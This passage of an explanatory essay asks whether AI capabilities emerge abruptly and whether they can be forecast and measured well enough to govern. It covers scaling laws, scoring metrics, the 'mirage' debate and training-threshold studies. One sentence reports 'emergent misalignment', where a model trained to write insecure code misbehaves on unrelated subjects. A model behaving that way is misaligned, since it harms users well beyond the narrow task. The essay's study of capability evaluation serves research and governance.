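# Are AI capabilities emergent, and can they be predicted and measured well enough to govern?

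## What does it mean to say that an AI capability is emergent or resists measurement?

Emergent capabilities are abilities that large AI models develop without anyone programming them in, and that smaller models of the same kind often lack. Adding three-digit numbers was an early example. People now worry about skills such as breaking into computer networks. Some researchers hold that these abilities arise from the models' complexity in ways that no one can foresee or systematically test for. Others hold that progress follows regular trends and that most of the apparent surprises come from how people score the tests. The dispute matters outside research because laws and company safety policies rely on testing models for dangerous abilities, which works only if the tests can detect those abilities in time.

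### Training, compute and loss

Most of the argument concerns language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude. A language model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion of them. The parameters start out random. During pretraining, the first stage of training, software gives the model a stretch of text, and the model outputs a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. The software then adjusts each parameter slightly to make the token that actually came next more probable. It repeats this across billions or trillions of tokens. Nobody enters grammar or facts by hand. An explainer from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes the resulting abilities as "discovered, not designed".

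A machine that continues text is useful because people can phrase many tasks as text to continue. Stanford HAI's *Examining Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2022) gives the example of translation, where the user types "The Swahili translation of 'artificial intelligence' is" and the model supplies the rest. This input is called a prompt. Developers also train the model further, most importantly through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training software strengthens whatever led to good answers.

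Loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Given the first three words, the model assigns a probability to "chocolate", and the loss for that word is the negative natural logarithm of that probability. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, a probability of 0.1 gives 2.30, and a probability of 1 gives zero. The model's loss on a long text is the average over all its words. Some writers call this number log-perplexity.

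*Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist (Pachocki, 2026), reports the losses of the company's models back to GPT-3.5 on one fixed body of its own code. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for a much later model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics (overfeed.news, *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post*, 2026). From GPT-3.5 to the later model, the probability assigned to the typical correct token therefore rose from roughly 37% to roughly 47%. That gain looks small, and one could not tell from it alone that the later model would produce new mathematics.

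Pretraining loss also doesn't reflect what a model gains later in training. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) points to two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, with roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, which developers apply after they measure pretraining loss.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that a training run uses. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish et al., 2020) estimates it at about six operations per parameter per token, two to make the prediction and four to work out the corrections. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion tokens, so its training used 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or about 3 × 10²³, operations.

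### What a scaling law says

Kaplan and colleagues trained many models of different sizes and found that loss falls along a smooth curve as compute grows. When developers choose the model's size sensibly for the budget and do not run short of data, the curve is

L(C) = (C₀ / C)^0.050

Here L is the loss, C is the training compute, and C₀ is a constant fitted to the data. Because the exponent is so small, the loss falls steadily, but each reduction takes a large increase in compute. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.050, or about 0.89. A loss of 3.00 would fall to 2.67 after a tenfold increase and to 2.38 after a hundredfold increase. Halving the loss would take 2²⁰, or about a million, times the compute.

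The formula is only a fit to observations. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models and arrived at a different version, which adds two terms to a minimum loss that no model can get below because text is partly unpredictable. One term shrinks as the model grows, and the other shrinks as the data grows. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that even this version predicts less accurately the further it is extrapolated beyond the models used to fit it. Still, the general pattern of smooth decline in loss has held across more than seven orders of magnitude, and it is the main evidence for those who think AI progress is regular.

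But the curve predicts loss, not capabilities. A company could know its next model's loss to two decimal places and have no idea whether the model will be able to plan a burglary. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark on OpenAI's chart that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss.

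### From outputs to scores

Researchers find out what a model can do by giving it tasks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, so that different models are tested on the same questions. One well-known benchmark, MMLU, combines 57 tests in subjects such as mathematics, history and law. Another, BIG-Bench, is a collection of more than 200 benchmarks from many contributors.

A benchmark also needs a metric, the rule that turns outputs into a score, and the choice of metric can change the score. Suppose a model is asked for 487 + 356 and replies 842 instead of 843. Exact match, the strictest common metric, gives this answer zero, as it would a nonsensical reply. A metric that gives credit for each correct digit awards the same answer two thirds of the marks. On a multiple-choice test with four options, a model that knows nothing scores about 25% by guessing, and this is the level researchers mean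 when they describe performance as "near random".

A score is also different from a capability. A capability is something a system can do when people prompt it properly, equip it with suitable tools and allow it enough attempts, whether or not anyone has tested for it. A score records how the system did on particular questions with a particular prompt. CSET gives the example of asking a model to "think step by step", which can make it much better at mathematical tasks without further training. The lower score from before anyone tried this was an accurate test result, but it understated the capability. Researchers use the term "elicitation" for the work of closing this gap.

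### Several meanings of "emergent"

In the broadest sense, an emergent ability is one that a model learns without being explicitly trained for it. GPT-3, for example, could multiply two-digit numbers, though it was trained only to predict text. As CSET observes, all of a neural network's abilities are emergent by this definition, so the term is of little use for distinguishing between them.

It also blurs two situations that Rogers and Luccioni (2023) separate in *Position*. In the first, developers did not know they were training an ability; in the second, the training data contained no basis for it. ChatGPT's ability to produce plausible (though often illegal) chess moves belongs to the first kind, since the web is full of chess transcripts. They knew of no evidence for the second kind. They added that nobody had a method for tracing an output to the relevant evidence in the training data,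 and that outsiders cannot settle the question when companies keep their data secret. That seems right, and it means that "nobody taught it this" usually describes what the developers intended rather than what the training data contained.

In machine learning, "emergent" usually has the meaning given by Wei, Tay and colleagues in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), who count an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. On a chart of score against model scale, the score stays near the level of guessing up to some size and then climbs well above it. That size can change, and Wei and colleagues allow that better training data may give a smaller model the same ability. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the field, calls their definition the most used in the academic literature.

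Taken literally, though, the definition also covers abilities that develop gradually. CSET's explainer points out that it mentions neither suddenness nor unpredictability, and gives the example of a professional basketball player who has abilities he lacked at age five. Those abilities fit the definition because they are absent in the smaller player and present in the larger one, yet they came from years of small improvements. Wei and colleagues plainly did not mean to include such cases, so the definition needs suddenness as an unwritten condition.

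*Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) explains an older sense of "emergence", used by physicists and complex-systems researchers. Emergence in this sense happens when the parts of a system organise themselves so that a new and often simpler description captures the system's behaviour. "Emergent misalignment" refers to a different finding, that training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, can make it misbehave on unrelated subjects.

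### Three claims that travel together

People who call AI capabilities emergent, and mean it as a warning, tend to assert three things at once:

1. Capabilities arrive abruptly.
2. Nobody can predict their arrival.
3. Nobody can measure them properly, even in a finished model.

Any of these can be true while the other two are false, and everyday cases show it.

When a reservoir fills behind a dam, no water runs over the spillway for months, and then one morning it does. The change is abrupt, but an engineer who has been reading the depth gauge could have predicted the week it would happen, and anyone can measure the flow once it starts.

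By contrast, an exchange rate mostly moves in tiny steps over five years, and its value at any moment is public to several decimal places. Yet professional forecasters don't know where it will be at the end of the five years, even though they have a strong incentive to find out.

A small town's volunteer fire brigade becomes gradually more prepared with each drill and each new engine, as everybody expects. But no drill reproduces the sort of fire that comes once in a century, so even if the brigade passes every exercise the town can stage, the town still won't know how well the brigade would cope with such a fire.

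If dangerous capabilities arrive abruptly but on a predictable schedule, a developer can have safeguards ready beforehand. If they arrive gradually but unpredictably, frequent testing gives warning, so failing to forecast them does fairly little harm. Measurement problems are worse than either because they undermine both remedies. Forecasts are not much use if no one can check them against the finished model, nor is frequent testing if it may miss the capability.

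Measurement can also be partial. CSET notes that evaluations can generally show that a capability is present but not that it is absent. If a model breaks into a test network, the testers know it has the skill to do so. If it fails, it may lack the skill, or the testers may have used the wrong prompt. So even a good test may give only a lower bound on what a model can do, which is useful but less than a regulator would like.

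### The trouble with "thus"

Abruptness and unpredictability are easy to conflate, and the founding definition of emergent abilities does so with the word "thus". Wei and colleagues describe these abilities as absent in small models and present in large ones, then write that "thus they cannot be predicted by simply extrapolating the performance improvements" of the smaller models.

The claim is fair if it covers only extrapolation from small models' scores. If every small model scores at the level of guessing, those scores give no sign of when a larger model will do better. But the abstract of the same paper calls emergent abilities an "unpredictable phenomenon" without that restriction. That doesn't follow, because a different measure might still predict them. The spillway was also dry at every lower water level, but the water's depth predicted when it would flow.

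Language models have quantities of this kind. Suppose a question has one right answer and one plausible wrong answer, and a model always gives the answer to which it assigns the highest probability. The figures below are invented and describe four such models of increasing size.

| Model | Probability of right answer | Probability of tempting wrong answer | Loss on right answer | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
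| Smallest | 5% | 80% | 3.00 | wrong |
| Small | 15% | 60% | 1.90 | wrong |
| Medium | 30% | 45% | 1.20 | wrong |
| Large | 45% | 30% | 0.80 | right |

The marks alone show three failures and then a sudden success. But as the models get larger, the probability of the right answer catches up with that of the wrong one, so someone who sees the probabilities can make a decent guess, after the medium model, about how the next one will do. The ability's arrival is therefore predictable, even though all the smaller models lack it.

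Wei and colleagues found something like this in six BIG-Bench tasks, where the loss on the correct answers began improving at smaller model sizes than the scores did. They noted that this improvement does not show at what scale the scores will rise. The table supports their point, because a forecaster would need to know how the loss on the wrong answer is changing as well as the loss on the right one. Someone also has to think of a capability before anyone can forecast it. A team that never considers whether its model can forge a signature will not be tracking any quantity that bears on forgery.

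A capability can be predictable even if smaller models lack it, but finding some quantity that changes smoothly as models get larger does not guarantee that the capability can be predicted. Whether a given capability is predictable has to be tested, and the answer may well differ between arithmetic and hacking.

Forecasters, developers and regulators have different needs for prediction and measurement. Forecasters mainly need prediction, because they want to know when a capability will arrive. Developers need forecasts before they commit to a large training run and measurements before they release the result. Pachocki proposes linking the two by having companies agree on limits to loss and cross each one only when their ability to understand and monitor their models has reached a set milestone. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan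 (2026), welcomes shared measures but notes that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, so a limit on loss leaves out that stage. Regulators are the most exposed to failures of measurement. A rule that demands stronger safeguards once a model reaches a certain level of dangerous ability can still work if forecasts are wrong, but only if somebody can tell when a model has reached that level.

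## Do capabilities appear suddenly as models grow, or does the scoring make it look so?

The belief that capabilities arrive abruptly comes mainly from charts published between 2020 and 2022. Each chart plots the scores of one family of models, from smallest to largest. Scores stay at zero or at the level of guessing for most model sizes, then rise sharply for the largest. In 2023 three researchers at Stanford argued that the scoring rules produced this pattern. They were right about much of the evidence, but their argument is narrower than people often take it to be.

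### The evidence of 2022

Addition is the best-known case. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez et al., 2022) drew attention to GPT-3's results on sums of two three-digit numbers. Versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters got under 1% right, the 13-billion version got 8%, and the full 175-billion model got 80%. The paper's second example is DeepMind's language model Gopher, whose scores on MMLU rose in a similar way. Versions below 6 billion parameters scored under 30%, where guessing gives 25%, and the 280-billion version scored 60%. The third example is weaker. When Google's program-writing models roughly doubled in size, from 68 to 138 billion parameters, the share of their programs that solved the problem rose from 6% to 13%.

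Ganguli and colleagues saw no conflict between these jumps and the smooth fall in loss. Loss is an average over every kind of text, and any single task is a tiny part of what a model can output, so performance on one task can change quickly while the average barely moves. They compared this to weather, where a single day is much harder to predict than the average for the season.

Wei and colleagues then collected dozens of such cases and listed the scale at which each ability first appeared. A few of their entries follow. Chinchilla is another DeepMind model, and PaLM is one of Google's.

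| Ability | Model family | Parameters | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10²² |
| Four- and five-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| MMLU, average of 57 topics | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| MMLU, 30 topics | Chinchilla | 70 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ |
| Word in Context | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

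Two of the co-authors also sorted all 210 BIG-Bench tasks by how scores changed as models grew. They classified 67 tasks as emergent and 58 as improving smoothly, and most of the rest were flat or too erratic to classify. They found no clear pattern in which types of task were especially prone to jumps, and were surprised that arithmetic had relatively few.

Word in Context, the last row of the table, tests whether a model can tell when a word means different things in different sentences. With one worked example in the prompt, neither the largest GPT-3 nor the largest Chinchilla did better than guessing. GPT-3's developers suspected that the problem was the model's design, which reads text in one direction only, and suggested training a model of similar size that reads in both. Google later trained PaLM, which has the same one-way design but used about eight times GPT-3's compute, and it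 did better than guessing. The people who knew GPT-3 best had misjudged what it would take to raise the score, which is good evidence that the ability was hard to predict. The result is weaker evidence that the ability appeared abruptly, because the next smaller version of PaLM had only about a ninth as many parameters and nobody had tested anything in between.

Similar gaps occur throughout the collection. GPT-3 has no version between 13 and 175 billion parameters, so the chart can't show whether its score rose from 8% to 80% suddenly or steadily. The thresholds also differ between model families. LaMDA, an earlier Google model, needed 68 billion parameters for the arithmetic that GPT-3 began to manage at 13 billion. On 14 BIG-Bench tasks, a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters beat chance, while much larger versions of GPT-3 and LaMDA did not. A threshold for addition such as "13 billion"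 therefore applies only to one family of models, trained in one way.

Wei and colleagues had also wondered whether the scoring caused the jumps, so they checked LaMDA's loss on six of the BIG-Bench tasks and found that it improved while the scores stayed flat. But on the three tasks that require a written answer, the loss curve also had an "elbow", a bend at the model size where the scores jumped. Exact-match scoring doesn't affect the loss, so the elbow suggests that something about the models' progress changed there too. Wei and colleagues concluded that strict scoring was at best an incomplete explanation, partly because scores also jumped on multiple-choice tests, where models don't write long answers that could be slightly wrong.

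### How steady improvement can look like a jump

A year later Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, turned this suspicion into a formula. They begin with a scaling law. Suppose that a model's loss per token on some task falls smoothly with its number of parameters N, for example as

loss = (c / N)^a

where c and a are constants. The argument doesn't need this exact form, only a smooth decline. Loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the right token, so turning it round gives the probability p of getting one token right:

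p = e^(−loss)

As the model grows, p climbs smoothly towards 1. Now suppose that a correct answer is L tokens long and that the metric is exact match, so a single wrong token spoils it. If the model's errors on different tokens are independent, it gets the whole answer right with probability

accuracy ≈ p × p × … × p = p^L

Take an answer of ten tokens, and four models of increasing size.

| Chance of getting one token right | Tokens right on average, out of 10 | Whole answer right |
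|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 70% | 7 | 3% |
| 90% | 9 | 35% |
| 98% | 9.8 | 82% |

The middle column improves at every step. The right-hand column stays near zero for the first two models and then rises sharply, though both columns describe the same outputs.

A small test makes this worse. The first model's true accuracy is about one in a thousand, so on a test of 100 questions it has about a 90% chance of getting every one wrong. The testers would then record a zero, and the model would appear to lack the ability. One of the six tasks that Wei and colleagues examined had only 32 questions, so the smallest change it could show was about three percentage points.

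Multiple-choice tests need a separate explanation because the answer is often a single token. Here the jump comes from a threshold, because a model earns no mark until the right answer becomes its most probable one, as with the four invented models earlier. The Brier score has no such threshold. On a two-option question, it is the squared difference between 1 and the probability the model gives the right option, so lower is better. Models that give that option 20%, 40%, 49% and 51% score 0.64, 0.36, 0.26 and 0.24. Only the last would be marked correct, though its Brier score is only slightly better than the third model's.

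This answers the point about multiple choice for a single question, but a benchmark averages over many. If the questions cross the threshold at different model sizes, the average will rise gradually, however sharp each crossing is. The average will jump only if many questions cross at about the same size, and the threshold doesn't explain why they would. Wu and Lo (2025), in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, offer one possible reason why the average stays flat before the jump. They grouped questions by difficulty and found that, as models grew, performance on hard questions got worse and then recovered, while performance on easy ones rose, dipped and then improved steadily. In such cases, the two trends cancel out early on, so the average stays flat even though scores in both groups are changing.

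The assumption of independent errors is also false, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge. A model that has learned to carry digits tends to get every digit right, while one that hasn't tends to get several wrong together. The formula still works well enough as a rough guide to the shape of the curve, which is how they use it.

When scoring is strict, so that every token must be right, accuracy ≈ e^(−L × loss), where L is the number of tokens in the answer and loss is the average per token. A ten-token answer therefore behaves like a one-token answer with ten times the loss. On the usual chart, where each step along the horizontal axis multiplies the size of the model, a longer answer moves the curve to the right without making it steeper. Scores for short answers seem to rise gently because the steep part of their curve occurs at model sizes too small to appear on the chart. Strict scoring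 can therefore explain why scores rise late, but how steeply they rise depends on how fast the models' loss on that task falls.

By the same formula, GPT-3's rise from 8% to 80% on addition means that the loss on a whole answer fell to about an eleventh of its earlier value as the model grew thirteenfold. Under the scaling law of Kaplan and colleagues, a thirteenfold increase in compute lowers the loss on general text by only about 12%. So even if the ability to add grew perfectly smoothly, it grew far faster than the general trend would suggest. Smooth growth that fast may be only mildly reassuring to someone who worries about sudden capabilities.

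### Three tests of the argument

Schaeffer and colleagues tested the idea on GPT-3, on BIG-Bench and on models that process images.

Miranda's team tested the four sizes of GPT-3 that OpenAI offered to the public, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, on multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit ones. In AIhub's interview *Are emergent abilities of large language models a mirage?* (2024), Miranda says they plotted the curves from the formula before checking whether the models reproduced them. Under exact match, the models showed the familiar jump on answers of four or five digits. The team then rescored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to correct the answer. By the formula, this distance should be about L × (1 − p), which has no flat stretch, and the scores did improve steadily. When the team added more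 test questions, even the smallest model scored above chance under exact match. Accuracy fell with the length of the answer at roughly the rate the formula implies.

The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* disputes nearly every part of this argument. Its best objection is to the replacement metric, edit distance, which measures how much the reply looks like the answer. If a model says that 4237 + 5487 is 2724 instead of 9724, edit distance scores the reply as nearly right because only one digit is wrong, though it is off by 7,000. A reply of 9999 when the answer is 10000 is off by only one, but it scores as completely wrong because no digit matches. A model could therefore improve its score for some time without learning to add.

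The survey also objects that the chart with the extra test questions has a logarithmic vertical axis, on which a rise from below 10% to nearly 100% looks modest. This is true but less serious. Schaeffer and colleagues don't deny that exact-match accuracy rises a lot between the last two models. They say it rises about as much as it should if p is improving smoothly. A logarithmic axis is a sensible way to check that, because it makes small accuracies visible. I think a more serious weakness is that the chart covers only four models.

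The largest model has 26 times as many parameters as the next largest, so a smooth line through four points could easily miss a sudden jump between those two sizes.

For BIG-Bench, the team had to work mostly from published scores. They reasoned that jumps caused by the models should appear under any metric, while jumps caused by the scoring should cluster under a few harsh ones. In a list of emergent abilities that Wei had annotated by hand, only four of BIG-Bench's 39 preferred metrics appeared, and two of them, exact match and multiple-choice grade, accounted for over 92% of the cases. How much this proves depends on how many BIG-Bench tasks use those two metrics, because a metric that most tasks use would account for most of the jumps even if it didn't cause them.

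They also ran an automatic search using an "emergence score", which divides the gap between a model family's best and worst results by the typical (median) step from one model to the next. At most five of the 39 metrics showed possible jumps. According to *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a case had to score above 100 to count, which is very strict. Four models scoring 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% show what looks like a clear jump, but the steps between them are 5, 10 and 70 points, so the median step is 10 and the emergence score is 85 / 10, or 8.5. A search that misses this case will miss many others, so the hand-annotated list is the better evidence.

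LaMDA's full outputs were public, so the team could check more directly. They took tasks on which LaMDA's multiple-choice grade jumped and rescored them with the Brier score, and the jumps disappeared. According to the survey, this check covered three tasks, one of which had no real jump under the original metric either.

Nobody had reported sudden abilities in image models, so the team tried to produce some through their choice of metric. They trained a series of small networks to compress and rebuild photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. Then they invented a metric that counts a photograph only if its error is below a fixed cutoff, and the same networks seemed to acquire the ability suddenly. They got a similar result with handwritten characters by giving credit only when a network classified several images in a row correctly. These experiments show that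 a metric can create a jump where the underlying error has none. Only the first two tests bear on whether the jumps in language models arose the same way.

### Jumps that partial credit does not remove

Wei and colleagues had already plotted results for three BIG-Bench tasks that require written answers, using every metric the benchmark provides for those tasks. Several of these metrics give partial credit, and the jumps remained under all of them. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* cites this result as one of its main reasons for thinking some emergent abilities are real, along with a sudden improvement in French-to-English translation under BLEU, a common translation metric that gives partial credit.

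But metrics that give partial credit can also be harsh. BLEU compares runs of up to four words in a model's answer with runs in a reference answer, and multiplies the results. A three-word answer has no run of four, so basic BLEU gives it zero even if it matches the reference perfectly. Schaeffer and colleagues simulated BLEU and a related metric, ROUGE-L-Sum, and found that both drop sharply when the error rate per token rises only slightly, for example from 5% to 10%. A jump under BLEU is therefore not much better evidence of a sudden gain in capability than a jump under exact match. The elbow in LaMDA's loss is harder to dismiss, and some later studies have found jumps under continuous measures such as the Brier score and loss.

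The Stanford team argues only that "some previously claimed emergent abilities appear to be mirages", and adds that language models may well have others that are real. It also raises a statistical concern that applies to both camps. BIG-Bench has about 220 tasks, 40 metrics and ten model families, which make up to 88,000 combinations, and in a collection that large a few curves will jump by chance.

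A chart of exact-match scores can't show on its own that a model changed suddenly. Anyone who makes that claim also needs a second measure without thresholds, a test with enough questions to detect low accuracy, and preferably more models around the supposed jump. Few of the 2022 examples had all of these.

### When only a complete answer is any use

Stanford HAI's *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* criticizes exact match scoring for treating an answer that is off by one digit as no better than one that is off by a billion. This is a fault when a researcher wants to follow a model's progress, but some tasks do require an exact answer. A bank transfer needs every digit of the account number to be right, and a program that fails to run because of one wrong character is of little use to the person who asked for it, however many of its other characters are right.

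In such cases the strict metric measures what people care about, so a jump in the score is a jump in usefulness. Of the four models with ten-token answers, the second gives a usable answer 3% of the time, and a customer will probably give up on it, while the fourth gives one 82% of the time, and a customer may build a business on it. That difference matters to competitors and regulators even though the chance of getting each token right rose gradually. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that the best metric depends on what people want, and say they know of no study of whether human judgments have thresholds of this kind.

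The same reasoning applies to tasks with several steps. If a fraud has ten steps that must all succeed, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time will complete the fraud about one time in three, and one that gets each right half the time will almost never complete it.

A model that almost never succeeds at a task may still succeed for an attacker who can keep trying. Suppose the weakest model in the table makes a thousand separate attempts at a ten-token answer, and it is easy to tell when one has worked, as with a password. Its chance of at least one success is about 62%. Yet a tester who asked it 100 such questions, with one attempt each, would most likely report a score of zero. If capability includes what a model can do with enough attempts, then a strict metric misleads most on the flat part of the curve, where it makes the model look safer than it is.

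### Thousands of models at once

Nearly all of this evidence comes from a handful of model families. In *Breaking Myths in LLM Scaling and Emergent Abilities* (2025), Sun and Wang examined many more models, using results from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public website that ran the same tests on any model people submitted. One set of results covered 1,186 models on six benchmarks, and another covered 4,569 models on six harder ones. According to *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, Sun and Wang found no sharp transition on any of the twelve benchmarks. Scores changed gradually with the number of parameters, though not always upwards. Gains levelled off at around 7 billion parameters on the easier benchmarks and around 84 billion on the harder ones. Beyond those sizes, results became erratic, and scores declined on three of the harder benchmarks.

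In *Comprehensive Reassessment of Large-Scale Evaluation Outcomes in LLMs*, an earlier analysis of the smaller set, Sun, Wang and Søgaard (2024) fitted a smooth curve relating each benchmark's scores to the number of parameters, while allowing for differences between model designs. The curve was close to a straight line on grade-school mathematics and on a test of common sense. On TruthfulQA, which checks whether models repeat popular falsehoods, the curve fell, rose and fell again.

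Sun and colleagues take the absence of a flat start as evidence that abilities don't emerge suddenly. The leaderboard used ordinary accuracy scores, so if harsh metrics always produced jumps, some should have shown up here. But jumps would be hard to detect with this method even if every family had one. If one family jumped at 5 billion parameters, another at 20 billion and a third at 80 billion, their average would rise in three smaller steps. With dozens of families, the steps would blend into a slope, and fitting a smooth curve would hide any that remained. Thresholds do differ this much between families, as the arithmetic results for GPT-3 and LaMDA show.

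The sample's 1,186 models are not all independent evidence, because about 63% were fine-tuned, meaning that they were existing models trained a little further, and 54% shared the design of Meta's Llama. Only about 2% had between 35 and 80 billion parameters, so the curves are least reliable at the sizes where many of the 2022 jumps occurred. The curve for MMLU appears flat until about 1.3 billion parameters and rises only after that.

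The study is more convincing about the field as a whole than about any one model family. Someone who tracks public models across families will see abilities spread gradually, but that is little help to a developer about to train the next model in a particular family.

### A smooth curve is not a forecast

Schaeffer and colleagues studied existing models on tasks with known jumps in performance, and found a metric under which the jumps disappeared. They did not use small models to predict what a larger one could do. Their research therefore doesn't support a claim as strong as the subheading in Stanford HAI's article, "Artificial General Intelligence Will Be Foreseeable". Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, told Quanta Magazine (2024) that the Schaeffer paper doesn't explain how to predict which metrics will show an abrupt improvement, or when.

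The formula might have helped a forecaster in 2020 predict GPT-3's accuracy at addition. Suppose the forecaster had seen only the two smaller results, 1% at 6 billion parameters and 8% at 13 billion, and had assumed that accuracy follows e^(−L × loss), with the loss falling as a power law. Those two results are just enough to fix the formula's two unknown numbers. At 175 billion parameters, the formula then gives an accuracy of about 72%, close to the actual 80%, whereas a straight line through the same two scores would have been useless.

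But the smaller model's score was given only as "under 1%". If its true accuracy was 0.1%, the same calculation gives 92%. The forecaster would have needed at least several hundred test questions to tell these two cases apart. The formula has two unknowns, so it fits two results perfectly whether or not it is true, and the data could not have revealed a mistake. The calculation works here partly because the 13-billion-parameter model had already begun to add. The forecaster could not have fitted the formula to scores that were all zero.

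Schaeffer and colleagues advise forecasters to prefer metrics that change continuously or, if they have to use a strict one, to collect enough test questions to measure very low accuracies. This advice helps once somebody has picked the task. It also requires a continuous measure that tracks the ability itself, and edit distance showed how easily a measure can track something else. For addition, the probability that a model assigns to the correct sum is a reasonable choice. Nobody has an equally obvious measure for planning a fraud, which has many right answers and no list of them to compare against.

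## Are there sudden changes in training that no choice of scoring removes?

Strict scoring explains many of the jumps reported in 2022, but not the elbow in LaMDA's loss. Several groups have since looked for sudden changes that scoring could not have produced. Some tested copies of a model saved throughout its training. Others trained the same model hundreds of times, or watched single components form inside a model. They found real discontinuities, mostly in small models and on simple tasks, and some of these were predictable.

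### A threshold in the loss

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. They saved a copy of each model about every 43 billion tokens, tested the copies on twelve benchmarks, and plotted the scores against pretraining loss instead of model size. On each benchmark, the points from all three models fell on one curve. A small model trained for a long time scored about the same as a large one trained briefly when their losses were equal.

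On eight of the benchmarks, scores improved from the start as loss fell. On the other four, they stayed at chance until loss fell to about 2.2. Those four were MMLU, a Chinese exam benchmark called C-Eval, and the English and Chinese versions of a set of school mathematics problems. Du and colleagues suspect that these four behave differently because they are harder. The multiple-choice format alone doesn't cause the flat stretch, because scores improved from the start on RACE, a reading test with much the same format as MMLU, except that it supplies an article to answer from.

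They then rescored MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous measures. The first, the probability that the model assigns to the correct option, began to improve at the same threshold as accuracy. The second, the Brier score, improved earlier, but this doesn't necessarily support the scoring explanation, because a model can improve its Brier score without learning anything about the questions. When the score adds up the squared errors on all four options, a model that always answers "A" with certainty gets 1.5 on average, and one that gives every option 25% gets 0.75, though neither uses the question. Only a score below 0.75 indicates knowledge, and the models didn't achieve one until their loss fell below the threshold.

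This is good evidence that a flat stretch can be real. It is weaker evidence of suddenness, because scores climbed gradually after the threshold. Du and colleagues also didn't try continuous measures on the mathematics problems, where exact-match scoring could hide early progress. The figure of 2.2 applies only to their text and their way of dividing it into tokens, so it can't be compared with OpenAI's losses of below 1, which were measured on the company's own code.

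### Equal loss, unequal abilities

Elhady, Agirre and Artetxe (2025), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models under Continued Pretraining for Language Adaptation*, found pairs of models with equal loss but different abilities, so loss alone does not determine what a model can do. They took models trained mostly on English and trained two versions of each further, one on Basque only and the other on a mixture of Basque and 20% English. They then measured perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss, on Basque text that neither version had been trained on.

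| Starting model | Added text | Perplexity in Basque | Accuracy on Basque tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 13 billion parameters | Basque and English | 2.82 | 42.5% |
| Llama 2, 13 billion parameters | Basque only | 2.79 | 35.2% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | Basque and English | 1.73 | 55.8% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | Basque only | 1.82 | 54.8% |

The Basque-only version of Llama 2 predicted Basque text very slightly better than the other version, but scored seven points lower on the tests. For Llama 3.1, which was already much better at Basque, the gap in test scores was under one point.

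Elhady and colleagues found a possible cause using a smaller version of Llama 2, with 7 billion parameters. With English in the mixture, the model's accuracy rose by eight points between steps 2,000 and 4,000 of a 10,000-step run. Without English, its accuracy never rose sharply. They then gave both versions a test that contains no language. The prompt shows a few lists of numbers, each followed by, for example, its largest number, and the model has to work out the rule and apply it to a new list. The Basque-only version started at 45% on this test and dropped almost to zero within the first few steps of training. It had lost much of its ability to learn a task from examples in the prompt, which the Basque tests also require. Including English in only the first tenth of the run prevented the loss of accuracy on the Basque tests.

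Du and colleagues claimed only that models with equal loss perform equally when they learn from the same text. The text differed here, so the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* goes too far in treating this experiment as a direct contradiction of their claim. Still, developers change their training data from one model to the next, so much ordinary practice falls outside the claim. The sudden change in this experiment also came with an early warning. The two versions' test scores separated at around step 3,000, but the number-list test would have revealed the problem almost at once.

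### One recipe, two outcomes

Most charts of emergent abilities show one training run at each model size. A number called the random seed fixes the random choices in each run, such as the starting values of the parameters. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) examined what happens when only the seed changes.

Researchers trained small networks to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, using 200 seeds for each network size. At many sizes, some networks could add the longer numbers and others almost always failed, with few in between. As the networks grew, the share of successful runs mostly rose gradually, but the most common result switched from failure to success at a particular size.

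To see how this produces a jump, suppose that a successful run scores 90%, a failed run scores 5%, and the chance of success rises evenly with model size. Two laboratories each train one model at every size.

| Model size | Chance of success | Average over many runs | Laboratory A's run | Laboratory B's run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 13.5% | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 30% | 30.5% | 5% | 5% |
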